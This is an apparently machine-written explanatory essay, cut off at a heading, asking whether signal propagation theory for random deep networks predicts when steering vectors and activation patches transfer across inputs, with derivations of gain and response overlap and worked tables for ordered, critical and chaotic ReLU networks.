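# Does signal propagation theory predict when activation interventions transfer across inputs?

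## What are activation interventions, and when does one transfer?

An activation intervention changes a neural network's activations while the network runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input, so they differ with every input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. Researchers intervene on a language model's activations mainly to control the model or to explain it. To control it, they add a vector that makes the model more honest or more willing to refuse dangerous requests. To explain it, they copy activations from one run into another to find out which internal parts produce an answer. They develop both kinds of intervention on a limited set of prompts, sometimes a single pair, and then rely on them for other prompts, even though the same change can work on one prompt and backfire on another.

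Signal propagation theory describes how signals and small disturbances grow, shrink or become less alike as they pass through a deep network. An activation intervention is a disturbance that passes through every later layer, so the theory is an obvious candidate for predicting when an intervention will transfer across inputs. Judging whether it can do so requires some knowledge of how the theory works and a definition of transfer precise enough to use in calculations.

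### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding, which a stack of layers then revises. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and does no processing of its own.

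A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, by mixing in material from earlier positions with weights that depend on the text. A small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the update of a stream x as two additions:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

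x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Norm is normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length before attention or the MLP processes it. Some versions also subtract the mean, and most apply learned weights to the coordinates. The stream keeps its own length. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by a fixed unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

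Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector added at a middle layer is still there at the last layer unless a later layer writes its negative. The added vector also changes the input to the later layers, which changes what they write. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) captures both effects by expressing the steered logits as the unembedding of Norm(h + αv + R(α)), where h is the stream at the point of intervention, αv is the added vector, and R(α) is everything the later layers contribute. Because αv is the same for every prompt, any difference in the effect between prompts comes from h, R(α) and the normalization of the sum.

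### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe takes two sets of prompts, one that shows a behaviour and one that lacks it. For the concept "code safety", an example from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, these are safe prompts and malicious ones. The experimenter runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one chosen layer, averages within each set and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

On a new prompt, the intervention then replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv. The strength α sets how far the activation moves, and a negative α reverses the direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes two of the most common variants. Activation Addition uses one contrasting pair and adds the vector at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation. Nguyen and colleagues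 also describe directional ablation, which removes the activation's component along a unit vector r, turning x into x − (r·x)r. Only the direction of this change is fixed, since its size depends on how large the component along r already was for that input.

The recipe computes μ₊ − μ₋ from where two groups of activations lie, but the effect of moving an activation in that direction depends on the later layers. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) tested vectors in attention heads, the parallel subunits of attention, in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well but pushed behaviour the wrong way on average. Flipping the vector's sign corrects this, but it can't fix a vector that works on some inputs and reverses on others, a pattern that *Analyzing the Generalization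 and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) documented.

### Activation patching

Patching borrows its change from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out where the model handles the landmark, a researcher would

1. choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in";
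2. run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations;
3. run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP, with the saved one;
4. compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the untouched run;
5. repeat for every other activation of interest.

If a swap moves the answer toward Paris, the activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The result also depends on which prompt supplies the activations, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a result holds only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

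A patch is also an addition, since overwriting an activation a with a′ is the same as adding δ = a′ − a. But δ depends on the pair of prompts, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input. A patch can therefore affect two inputs differently even before later layers process the change.

### The first-order effect

Suppose the experimenter sums up the model's output on input x in one number m, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. Let g(x) be the gradient of m with respect to the activation at the point of intervention. It has one entry per coordinate, giving the change in m per unit change in that coordinate. For a small addition,

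effect(x) = m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α g(x)·v

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so it is large when v and g(x) point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they oppose each other. (If the vector goes in at several token positions, g(x) stands for the sum of the gradients at those positions.)

Attribution patching is this formula with δ in place of αv. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses it to save computing time, because two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the components at once, while real patching needs a new run for each. The formula also applies outside language models. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) derives a version for a network that generates particle-physics data. The aim there is to shift the masses of some particle pairs without changing the rest, so the steering vector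 must align with the gradients of the target pairs and as little as possible with the gradients of the others.

What g(x) contains becomes clearer with the Jacobian J(x), the matrix that gives the last layer's first-order response to a small change at the point of intervention. An addition αv arrives at the top as αJ(x)v. Its length relative to the original push, |J(x)v| / |v|, is the gain. If w(x) is the gradient of m with respect to the last layer's stream, the chain rule gives g(x)·v = w(x)·J(x)v, and hence

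effect(x) ≈ α × |v| × gain × |w(x)| × cos θ(x)

where θ(x) is the angle between the arriving response and w(x). For a logit difference between two fixed tokens, w(x) is, up to the final normalization, the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix, and those rows are the same for all inputs. Most of the variation then has to come from J(x).

It varies even though the weights do not. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) works out the case of a plain MLP, W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron. Its Jacobian is

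A(h) = W₂ Diag(φ′(W₁h)) W₁

with the slopes of φ along the diagonal of the middle matrix. If φ is the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, every slope is 1 or 0, and each input in effect picks out its own subset of neurons for the push to travel through. Attention brings in further dependence through its mixing weights. Normalization divides a small push by the length of the stream it joins, so the same v counts for half as much in the next block on a token whose stream is twice as long.

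*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, removes this variation by averaging the Jacobian over a thousand prompts. The paper's reason is that a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with the particular use of that concept in context. Studying transfer requires keeping the variation, because it makes responses differ between prompts.

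### Transfer, and how it fails

An intervention transfers when it has an effect of the same sign and similar size on inputs that weren't used to construct it. In the first-order formula, this means g(x)·v must keep the same sign and a similar value across these inputs. How similar the values must be depends on the use, since applying a fixed α to all prompts requires closer agreement than only pushing in the right direction.

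Whether steering transfers also depends on the choice of m. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, steering shifts a given token's logit by exactly the same amount in every context, so its effect on the logits transfers perfectly. But the steering strength at which that token's probability peaks varies with the context, because the probability also depends on the logits before steering.

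Suppose the responses on two inputs point the same way, but the gain is 2 on one and 0.2 on the other. Other things equal, the effects have the same sign but differ tenfold in size, so no single α suits both. This is a mild failure of transfer, because a user who knew the gain on each input could adjust α accordingly.

A response that points in another direction is harder to deal with, because cos θ can change sign, and then a larger α increases the error. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured how closely responses agree in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. They trained a steering vector at each layer to improve reasoning, added it, and compared each token's shift in later layers with the average shift. The cosine between the two was at least 0.8 one layer later, declined with depth but never below 0.3, and rose again toward the output.

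If two tokens' responses each have a cosine of 0.3 with the average, and their departures from the average are unrelated, their cosine with each other is only about 0.3², or 0.09. Response overlap is the cosine between two inputs' responses to the same push. High overlap makes similar effects likely, but similar effects are also possible with low overlap, because m depends to first order on a single direction, w, and two responses can agree along w while differing in thousands of other directions.

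Finally, the push may be too large for the formula. The next term in the expansion is ½α² vᵀH(x)v, where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of m, so doubling α doubles the first-order term but quadruples this one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared first-order estimates with real patches on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, and it came mainly from nonlinearity in the layers after the patch. The second-order term also depends on the direction of the push. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the curvature of a behavioural loss along different directions of the steering vector in three models, and the largest value was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

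Steering vectors used in practice are often large. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the size of a change relative to the activation's own length, as ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, because the same α produces different perturbations at different layers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses a similar scale, with the median activation length as the unit, and sets the strength of an honesty vector to 1.0 because the model often became incoherent above that. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) cites an effective steering vector nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. In its own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, however, 1% of the activation's length was the largest addition that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within five points of the original.

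Even very large vectors can act selectively. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports on vectors much larger than the model's natural activation changes. In a Llama model, the vector for the right task had a normalized effect of 0.824, against −0.316 to 0.085 for four other directions of equal length. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows without bound, with the vector added at every token position, the logits approach those of the normalized vector alone. In that limit every input gives the same output, so the intervention offers little control.

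### One vector, two inputs

A two-dimensional example shows how an average can hide a reversal. Let v = (1, 0), and let the gradients on inputs A and B be

g(A) = (0.8, 0.1), so g(A)·v = 0.8

g(B) = (−0.3, 0.9), so g(B)·v = −0.3

With α = 1, the vector raises m by 0.8 on A and lowers it by 0.3 on B. The average effect is +0.25, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector works. A common score also averages over inputs, so it can hide the drop on B. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) takes m to be a logit difference and defines steerability as the slope of the mean output against the steering strength. For small α, that slope is the average of g(x)·v, which is 0.25 in this example.

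m is more sensitive to activation changes on input B than on A, since B's gradient is longer (0.95 against 0.81), but most of that gradient lies along the second coordinate, where v is zero. A unit vector at the same layer along the average gradient, roughly (0.45, 0.89), would have transferred, raising m by 0.45 on A and 0.67 on B. So the reversal is specific to this combination of vector and inputs.

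Over many inputs, g(x)·v has mean ḡ·v, where ḡ is the average gradient, and variance vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients. For A and B, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.55. If g(x)·v followed a normal distribution with those values over a large set of prompts, the vector would push about a third of them the wrong way. To predict transfer, a theory therefore has to predict how widely g(x)·v spreads over inputs, because the average size of a response doesn't determine which way a given input will move.

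## What does signal propagation theory say about random deep networks?

Signal propagation theory starts with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Averages over many random weights are predictable, so a few short formulas can track an input, or a small change to it, through any number of layers. These formulas give the gain of a perturbation and the length of the gradient g(x). How much they reveal about differences between inputs depends on what the theory averages over.

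### Averaging over random weights

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out the theory for a plain fully connected network, which has no residual stream. Each layer applies a nonlinear function φ to the previous layer's numbers, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and adds a vector of biases:

zₗ₊₁ = W φ(zₗ) + b

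The vector zₗ contains the pre-activations of the N neurons in layer l. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias from a normal distribution with variance σ_b². The choice of φ, σ_w² and σ_b² therefore defines a population of networks, and the theory describes a typical network in that population.

Width makes the problem tractable. A pre-activation is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem the pre-activations of a wide layer follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Such a distribution has only one free parameter, its variance. For a single input, the state of a layer then comes down to one number q, the mean square of the pre-activations, and each layer's q determines the next:

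qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² E[φ(z)²] + σ_b²

Here E is the average over a normal variable z with variance qₗ. The formula is called the length map. Physicists call this kind of theory a mean-field theory, because it replaces many individual neurons with their average. At infinite width, practically every network in the population behaves the same way, and in simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, individual networks followed the formula closely. Poole and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. With tanh and any nonzero bias, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers, whatever the length of the input.

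For two inputs, the theory also needs their correlation c, the cosine between their pre-activation vectors. Once both lengths have settled, the correlation map is

cₗ₊₁ = (σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + σ_b²) / q*

where z and z′ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation cₗ. Identical inputs remain identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point of this map. But inputs that are only nearly identical may move toward it or away from it.

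### Order, chaos and the critical line

Suppose someone adds a small vector u to the pre-activations of one layer. To first order, neuron j passes on φ′(zⱼ)uⱼ, its share of u times the slope of φ, and the next weight matrix mixes these N numbers with random weights of variance σ_w²/N. Averaged over the weights, the squared length of the perturbation changes by the factor

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²]

where z has variance q*. The squared distance between two inputs is proportional to 1 − c, so χ is also the slope of the correlation map at c = 1.

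When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and nearby inputs converge. In a tanh network, even inputs that start far apart end up with a correlation of 1, so a deep ordered network computes nearly the same thing for every input. When χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase and nearby inputs separate. Their separation eventually stops growing because every input has the same limited length, and the correlation settles at some value c* below 1. The two phases meet on the critical line, the set of variances for which χ = 1. For ReLU, the slope is 1 at half the neurons and 0 at the rest, so χ = σ_w²/2 and the critical weight variance is 2. For tanh, the line starts at σ_w² = 1 with no bias, and the critical weight variance increases with the bias variance.

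Since χ applies to squared length, the gain per layer is √χ. Over 50 layers,

- with χ = 0.9, a perturbation keeps 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of its length;
- with χ = 1, it keeps its length on average;
- with χ = 1.1, it grows by 1.1²⁵, or about 11 times.

A vector added halfway up would pass through only 25 layers, and the gains would be about 0.27 and 3.3. Small departures from the critical line therefore have large effects in a deep network. The Lyapunov exponent measures this effect as the average growth per layer of the logarithm of a perturbation's length. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) gives it as λ = ½ ln χ at a fixed point of the length map. This gives −0.053 for χ = 0.9 and +0.048 for χ = 1.1.

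*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz et al., 2016) showed that the squared length of a gradient also changes by the factor χ for each layer it travels back from the output, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In experiments on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude. The gradient g(x) that determines an intervention's first-order effect is one of these gradients, so for a random network χ predicts the length of g(x) but not its angle to a given vector v.

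### How deep a difference survives

Schoenholz and colleagues also asked how many layers it takes for the correlation between two inputs to lose all trace of its starting value. Near its fixed point, the gap |c − c*| shrinks roughly as e^(−l/ξ), and ξ is the depth scale. In the ordered phase,

ξ = −1 / ln χ

which gives 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. At χ = 1 it becomes infinite.

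In the ordered phase, the depth scale measures how deep into the network inputs stay distinguishable. In the chaotic phase, inputs remain different at any depth, but every pair ends up equally different, so the network no longer preserves which inputs resembled each other. *Deep Information Propagation* and its successors describe both outcomes as a failure of signals to propagate. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines "signal propagation" and in effect equates it with the preservation of correlations. The objection to the term is fair, since a chaotic network does carry differences between inputs to its output. It doesn't affect the mathematics, but it means that the claim that networks need to preserve correlations has to rest on experiments.

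An infinite depth scale doesn't preserve similarity perfectly either, because χ describes only very small differences. For larger ones, Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, uses the next term of the expansion. Writing ε for 1 − c,

εₗ₊₁ = χεₗ − κεₗ²

where κ depends on the curvature of φ. On the critical line, a pair that starts at ε₀ has ε₀/(1 + κε₀l) left after l layers. Take κ = 0.1 and 50 layers. A pair that starts at ε₀ = 1 ends at 0.17, and a pair that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.07, so a tenfold contrast has shrunk to a 2.5-fold one. In simulated tanh networks, Caesar found that information about similarity began to fall once κ times the depth reached about 2. Deeper networks therefore need a smaller κ, which for tanh means smaller signals that stay on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

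### Dynamical isometry

χ is an average over directions as well as over weights. A Jacobian stretches or shrinks different directions by different factors, its singular values, and Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, point out that the mean of their squares over L layers is χᴸ. With χ = 1 that mean is 1, but a Jacobian that multiplied 1% of directions by 10 and wiped out the rest would have the same mean. Dynamical isometry is the much stronger condition that all the singular values are close to 1. Every small perturbation then keeps its length, and the angles between perturbations survive too.

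The Jacobian of the whole network is a product of one factor DW per layer, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(z). Pennington and colleagues computed the distribution of its singular values with free probability, which extends probability theory to large random matrices. In each layer, the spread in the singular values of W and the variation in slope from neuron to neuron both widen this distribution, and their effects accumulate with depth.

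Gaussian weights, which are drawn independently from a normal distribution, always add spread because a Gaussian matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. Orthogonal weights add none, because an orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and preserves length in every direction. Any remaining spread comes from the slopes of the activation function. ReLU has slope 0 at half its neurons however small the signal is, so each layer discards part of any perturbation and the rest has to grow to keep the average at 1. Hard tanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines, has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside. Let p be the fraction of neurons in the sloping part. As q* shrinks, p approaches 1 and a hard tanh network with orthogonal weights becomes almost a pure rotation. For critical networks of depth L, the formulas of Pennington and colleagues give the following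 spread.

| Network with χ = 1 | Variance of the squared singular values | At 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian weights | L | 50 |
| Linear, orthogonal weights | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, Gaussian weights | 2L | 100 |
| ReLU, orthogonal weights | L | 50 |
| Hard tanh, Gaussian weights, p = 0.98 | L/p | 51 |
| Hard tanh, orthogonal weights, p = 0.98 | L(1 − p)/p | 1 |

The squared singular values average 1 in every row, but in the 50-layer linear network with Gaussian weights, the largest singular value is about 11.7. The direction this network stretches most therefore grows slightly more than an average direction does at χ = 1.1, while some other directions shrink almost to zero. *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018) extends the analysis to smooth functions such as erf, which closely resembles tanh, and confirms that no choice of nonlinearity can reduce the spread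 that comes from the weights.

Under isometry, any added vector would have a gain of about 1 at every input. The direction of the response could still differ between inputs, because the Jacobians at two inputs can be different rotations.

### What residual connections change

In the networks so far, each layer replaces the previous one. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed random networks with a residual stream x:

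xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Vφ(Wxₗ + b) + a

V is a second random matrix, with variance σ_v²/N, and a is a second bias. A perturbation now travels along two routes, unchanged through the sum and transformed through φ. The random weights make the two contributions uncorrelated on average, so their squared lengths add, and the growth factor per layer becomes

1 + σ_v² σ_w² E[φ′(z)²]

This factor is never below 1, so gradients cannot vanish in such a network. With tanh, the second term shrinks with depth. The mean square of x grows in proportion to depth, larger inputs push more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh, and the average squared slope falls roughly as 1/√l at layer l. Multiplying factors of the form 1 + C/√l over L layers makes perturbations grow by about e^(2C√L), whereas a constant second term would make them grow exponentially with depth. When the depth quadruples, the logarithm of this growth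 doubles, whereas in a plain network it would quadruple.

The correlation between inputs changes even more slowly. Its distance from its limit shrinks as a power of depth l, which for tanh is l^(−δ) with δ between 0.36 and 0.5. Because the correlation is still well away from its limit at ordinary depths, Yang and Schoenholz describe such networks as hovering near the edge of chaos.

Perturbations also grow polynomially when φ rises as xᵅ for positive x, with α between 3/4 and 1. For plain ReLU, their growth remains exponential, with a factor of 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2 per layer. But the squared length of x grows by nearly the same factor, so a small perturbation stays roughly the same size relative to x. Absolute and relative gain can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, which does not happen in plain networks once q has settled.

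Exponential growth disappears if each layer's contribution shrinks as the number of layers, L, increases. Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2019) do this in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* by making the weight variance proportional to 1/L. The growth factor per layer is then about 1 + c/L, so the total growth over L layers is about eᶜ at any depth. Here c is no longer a correlation but σ_w² times the average squared slope. The distribution of singular values depends only on c, whatever the activation function. By their formula, the singular values lie between 0.60 and 1.66 when c = 0.125, and between 0.22 and 4.6 when c = 1. Simulated networks with only 10 layers matched the prediction. A residual network with Gaussian weights and ReLU can therefore come close to isometry, whereas a plain network with the same weights and activation function cannot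 achieve it. Both analyses leave out attention, which changes the calculation again.

### Predicting which networks can learn

The theory was meant to predict trainability, or whether gradient descent can train a network at all from a given random start. The reasoning is that a network can't learn to treat inputs differently if the differences between them disappear on the forward pass or the gradients disappear on the backward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues tested this by training networks of 10 to 300 layers, with weight variances from 1 to 4, on two standard sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained when their depth was at most about 6ξ, or 57 layers for χ = 0.9. The rule held for both datasets and for different optimizers and training times. The factor of six was fitted to the results, not predicted, and corresponds to a signal that has shrunk about 400-fold.

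Dropout, which silences random neurons during training, allowed a sharper test of whether stable gradients are enough to train very deep networks. Two copies of the same input come out different because different neurons are silenced for each, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. The critical line disappears and ξ stays finite, but gradients can still keep a stable size. Silencing just 1% of the neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, with ξ still marking the boundary, so stable gradients were not enough.

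In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) adapted the theory to convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filter at every position. They used it to train tanh networks of 10,000 layers without residual connections or normalization. With an earlier orthogonal initialization scheme, networks thousands of layers deep reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images fell with depth, probably because spatial detail faded through the layers even at χ = 1. A modified scheme that preserves this detail removed the problem.

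Isometry affected how fast networks trained. Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks that all had χ = 1, and the most isometric tanh networks learned orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Tarnowski and colleagues matched the singular values of residual networks across activation functions. This made most of the learning curves similar, but sigmoid networks still learned much more slowly. The researchers concluded that the initial singular values don't fully determine how training goes.

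The theory's weakness is that the quantity that predicts success changes with the architecture. For residual networks with tanh, Yang and Schoenholz found that the best weight variance was the one that limited gradient growth. With ReLU, accuracy was highest where gradients grew most, just short of numerical overflow, and the distance between inputs was the better predictor. The correlation between inputs, which had marked the boundary well in plain networks, did not predict success in any of their experiments. So the formulas describe random networks accurately, but using them to predict a practical outcome, such as whether an intervention transfers, requires a separate test for each kind of network.

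### Mixed activations and finite width

In a random network without biases, with weights scaled to preserve very small signals, tanh makes the signal's variance decay with depth, while Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, makes it grow. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) assign each neuron one of the two functions at random. In the mean-field limit, with very small inputs, the two effects cancel when 32/35 of the neurons (about 91%) use Swish. In simulated networks with 20 layers of 500 neurons and inputs of variance 1, the transition between decay and growth came at about 83% Swish, where the measured Lyapunov exponent also crossed zero.

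In mean-field theory, a perturbation perpendicular to the signal follows χ, while one along the signal changes the signal's length and follows the slope of the length map. An added vector usually has a component of each kind, in proportions that depend on the input, so even this theory allows some variation in gain.

Lesser and Chowdhury then trained small networks on images and found the best test performance near the predicted mixture. These networks had only two hidden layers over which signals could decay or grow, so the result is weak evidence that criticality explains the performance.

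The other advance accounts for finite width, which makes the growth factor fluctuate from layer to layer. The logarithm of the distance between two nearby inputs therefore performs a random walk, and Caesar computed its drift. The fluctuations pull the typical distance below the average. For example, if each layer multiplies a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, its mean stays the same, but in most networks it falls by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Preserving the typical distance therefore requires a weight variance larger than the mean-field value, by about 8/N for tanh networks of width N with a bias variance of 0.05. At a width of 64, a network on the mean-field critical line shrinks squared distances about 14-fold over a hundred layers. The correction had little effect on learning in 96-layer networks of that width. Accuracy on MNIST was 90.3% with it and 89.3%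 without it, a difference within the error.

For interventions, the size of the fluctuations matters more than the drift. About two fifths of the walk's variance is common to all pairs of inputs in a given network, and the other three fifths varies from pair to pair. With Caesar's coefficients for tanh, the typical spread in gain over 50 layers is a factor of two at width 64, but only about 9% at width 4,096. These figures apply to pushes in random directions, which average over all the singular values. A vector that lies along a strongly amplified direction could have a very different gain. But for an arbitrary vector in a wide random network, the gain is nearly the same on every input, so any large spread in g(x)·v must come from the direction of the response.

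## What happens when the same perturbation is applied to two inputs?

In a wide random network, an arbitrary vector has nearly the same gain on every input, so its effects on different inputs can differ only in direction. The response overlap measures this difference, and the mean-field formulas give its value at each layer. The derivation below only combines these standard formulas and is not a published result about added vectors, though several papers contain the same factor in gradient calculations.

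### Deriving the overlap

Take the fully connected network zₗ₊₁ = Wφ(zₗ) + b, two inputs A and B whose pre-activations have correlation c, and a vector v added to the activations φ(z) of one layer. The next weight matrix turns v into the same change, u = Wv, on both inputs, so the overlap starts at 1. The nonlinearity then separates the responses. Neuron j passes on φ′(zⱼ)uⱼ, and its slope φ′(zⱼ) is generally different for A and B. The dot product of the two responses is therefore

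Σⱼ φ′(zⱼᴬ) φ′(zⱼᴮ) uⱼ²

Now suppose v is orthogonal to the activation vectors of both inputs. With normally distributed weights, u is then independent of zᴬ and zᴮ, and in a wide layer the sum is close to |u|² times the average product of the slopes. The following weight matrix multiplies dot products by σ_w² on average. From one layer to the next, the dot product therefore changes by the factor

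χ(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(z₁)φ′(z₂)]

where z₁ and z₂ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c. The squared length of each response changes by χ(1), which is the χ that separates order from chaos. So each layer multiplies the overlap by χ(c)/χ(1).

After this step the two responses differ, but in a wide layer both are still almost orthogonal to the activations, so the same argument applies at the next layer with that layer's value of c. The overlap after L layers is therefore the product of the L factors. No factor exceeds 1, so in a random network the overlap can't rise again once it has fallen. In a trained model, however, Sinii and colleagues found that the agreement between tokens' responses rose again near the output.

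The orthogonality condition matters in practice, because a steering vector usually has some component along an input's activations, and the formula ignores that component.

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same factor for backward signals. Their recursion, taken from earlier mean-field papers, multiplies the dot product of two inputs' gradients by σ_w² E[φ′(z₁)φ′(z₂)] at each layer. Like Schoenholz and colleagues, they assume that the backward pass uses weights independent of those in the forward pass. Under that assumption, the gradients g(A) and g(B) have the same cosine as the two responses to v.

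### What an overlap means for the effects

Suppose the measured output m is a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers, with the same random weights w for both inputs. Over many draws of w, the effects on A and B follow a joint normal distribution whose correlation equals the overlap ρ. The two effects have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 1 for identical responses and 1/2 for unrelated ones.

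With ReLU, a neuron contributes to the dot product only if both inputs activate it, so the factor χ(c)/χ(1) is the fraction of A's active neurons that B also activates. It equals 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the inputs' pre-activation vectors. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 are 60° apart, so the first layer removes a third of the overlap. Later layers remove less, because ReLU outputs are never negative, which makes the two inputs' activations more alike with depth. The numbers below are for a network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, which puts it on the critical line.

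| Layers passed | Correlation of the inputs at the last of them | Factor for that layer | Overlap | Chance of the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 50% |

After four layers, knowing the sign of the effect on A barely helps predict the sign on B. Yet by the tenth layer, the activations for the two inputs have a correlation of about 0.9. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee similar responses.

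In *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) found that 1 − c approaches 9π²/(2l²) at layer l for this network. Substituting this into the factor gives 1 − 3/l per layer, so over many layers the product falls as depth to the power −3. For smooth functions such as tanh, the factor is 1 − 2/l, so the overlap falls as depth to the power −2.

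These rates also imply that the overlap depends strongly on where the vector is added. In a deep critical ReLU network with L layers, a vector added at layer k reaches the output with an overlap of about (k/L)³, which is 1/8 halfway up and 0.42 three quarters of the way up. Adding the vector later gives a higher overlap because it passes through fewer layers and the inputs are already more alike when it is added.

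Low overlap makes transfer unlikely for a vector chosen without knowledge of the gradients, but a vector chosen with that knowledge can still transfer. Suppose every pair of inputs has an overlap of 0.08. In a very wide network, the cosine between each new input's gradient and the average gradient over many inputs is then √0.08, or 0.28. A vector along the average gradient therefore has the same effect on every input, 28% of the largest effect a vector of its length could have. At a width of 4,096, a random vector would typically reach only 1.6% of that maximum, and the sign of its effect would vary between inputs.

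### Order and chaos

Small changes to the ReLU network move it into the other two phases. Raising the bias variance to 0.25 and lowering the weight variance to 1.5 makes it ordered. Shifting the ReLU outputs to mean zero, rescaling them to unit variance, and setting the weight variance to 1 makes it chaotic. The table compares the three networks for inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5.

| Network | χ | Overlap after 4 layers | Overlap after 10 layers | Length of the response after 10 layers |
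|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Critical | 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Chaotic | 1.47 | 0.16 | 0.004 | 6.8 |

In the ordered network the inputs converge, the factor approaches 1, and the overlap levels off at about 0.14. Most of the overlap is lost in the early layers. If the vector is added ten layers later, when the inputs' correlation has reached 0.99, the overlap never falls below about 0.72. So the responses agree well across inputs once the inputs have nearly merged, but the responses almost vanish by the output.

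In the chaotic network, the response grows and its direction becomes specific to each input. The correlation between the inputs settles at c*, which is zero in this example, and the factor settles at χ(c*)/χ(1), or one half. An experimenter would see large effects on both inputs but could not predict one effect from the other.

On the critical line, the response keeps its length, and the overlap falls as a power of depth instead of exponentially. It falls more slowly when the activation function is less curved over the range of the signal. In Caesar's expansion of the correlation map, κ depends on this curvature, and the overlap after L layers is 1/(1 + κε₀L)², where ε₀ is the starting value of 1 − c. With ε₀ = 0.5 and 50 layers, the overlap is 0.08 for κ = 0.1 and 0.64 for κ = 0.01. A nearly linear network thus preserves both the length of the response and its agreement across inputs, but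 it lacks most of the nonlinearity that makes a deep network useful.

### The neural tangent kernel

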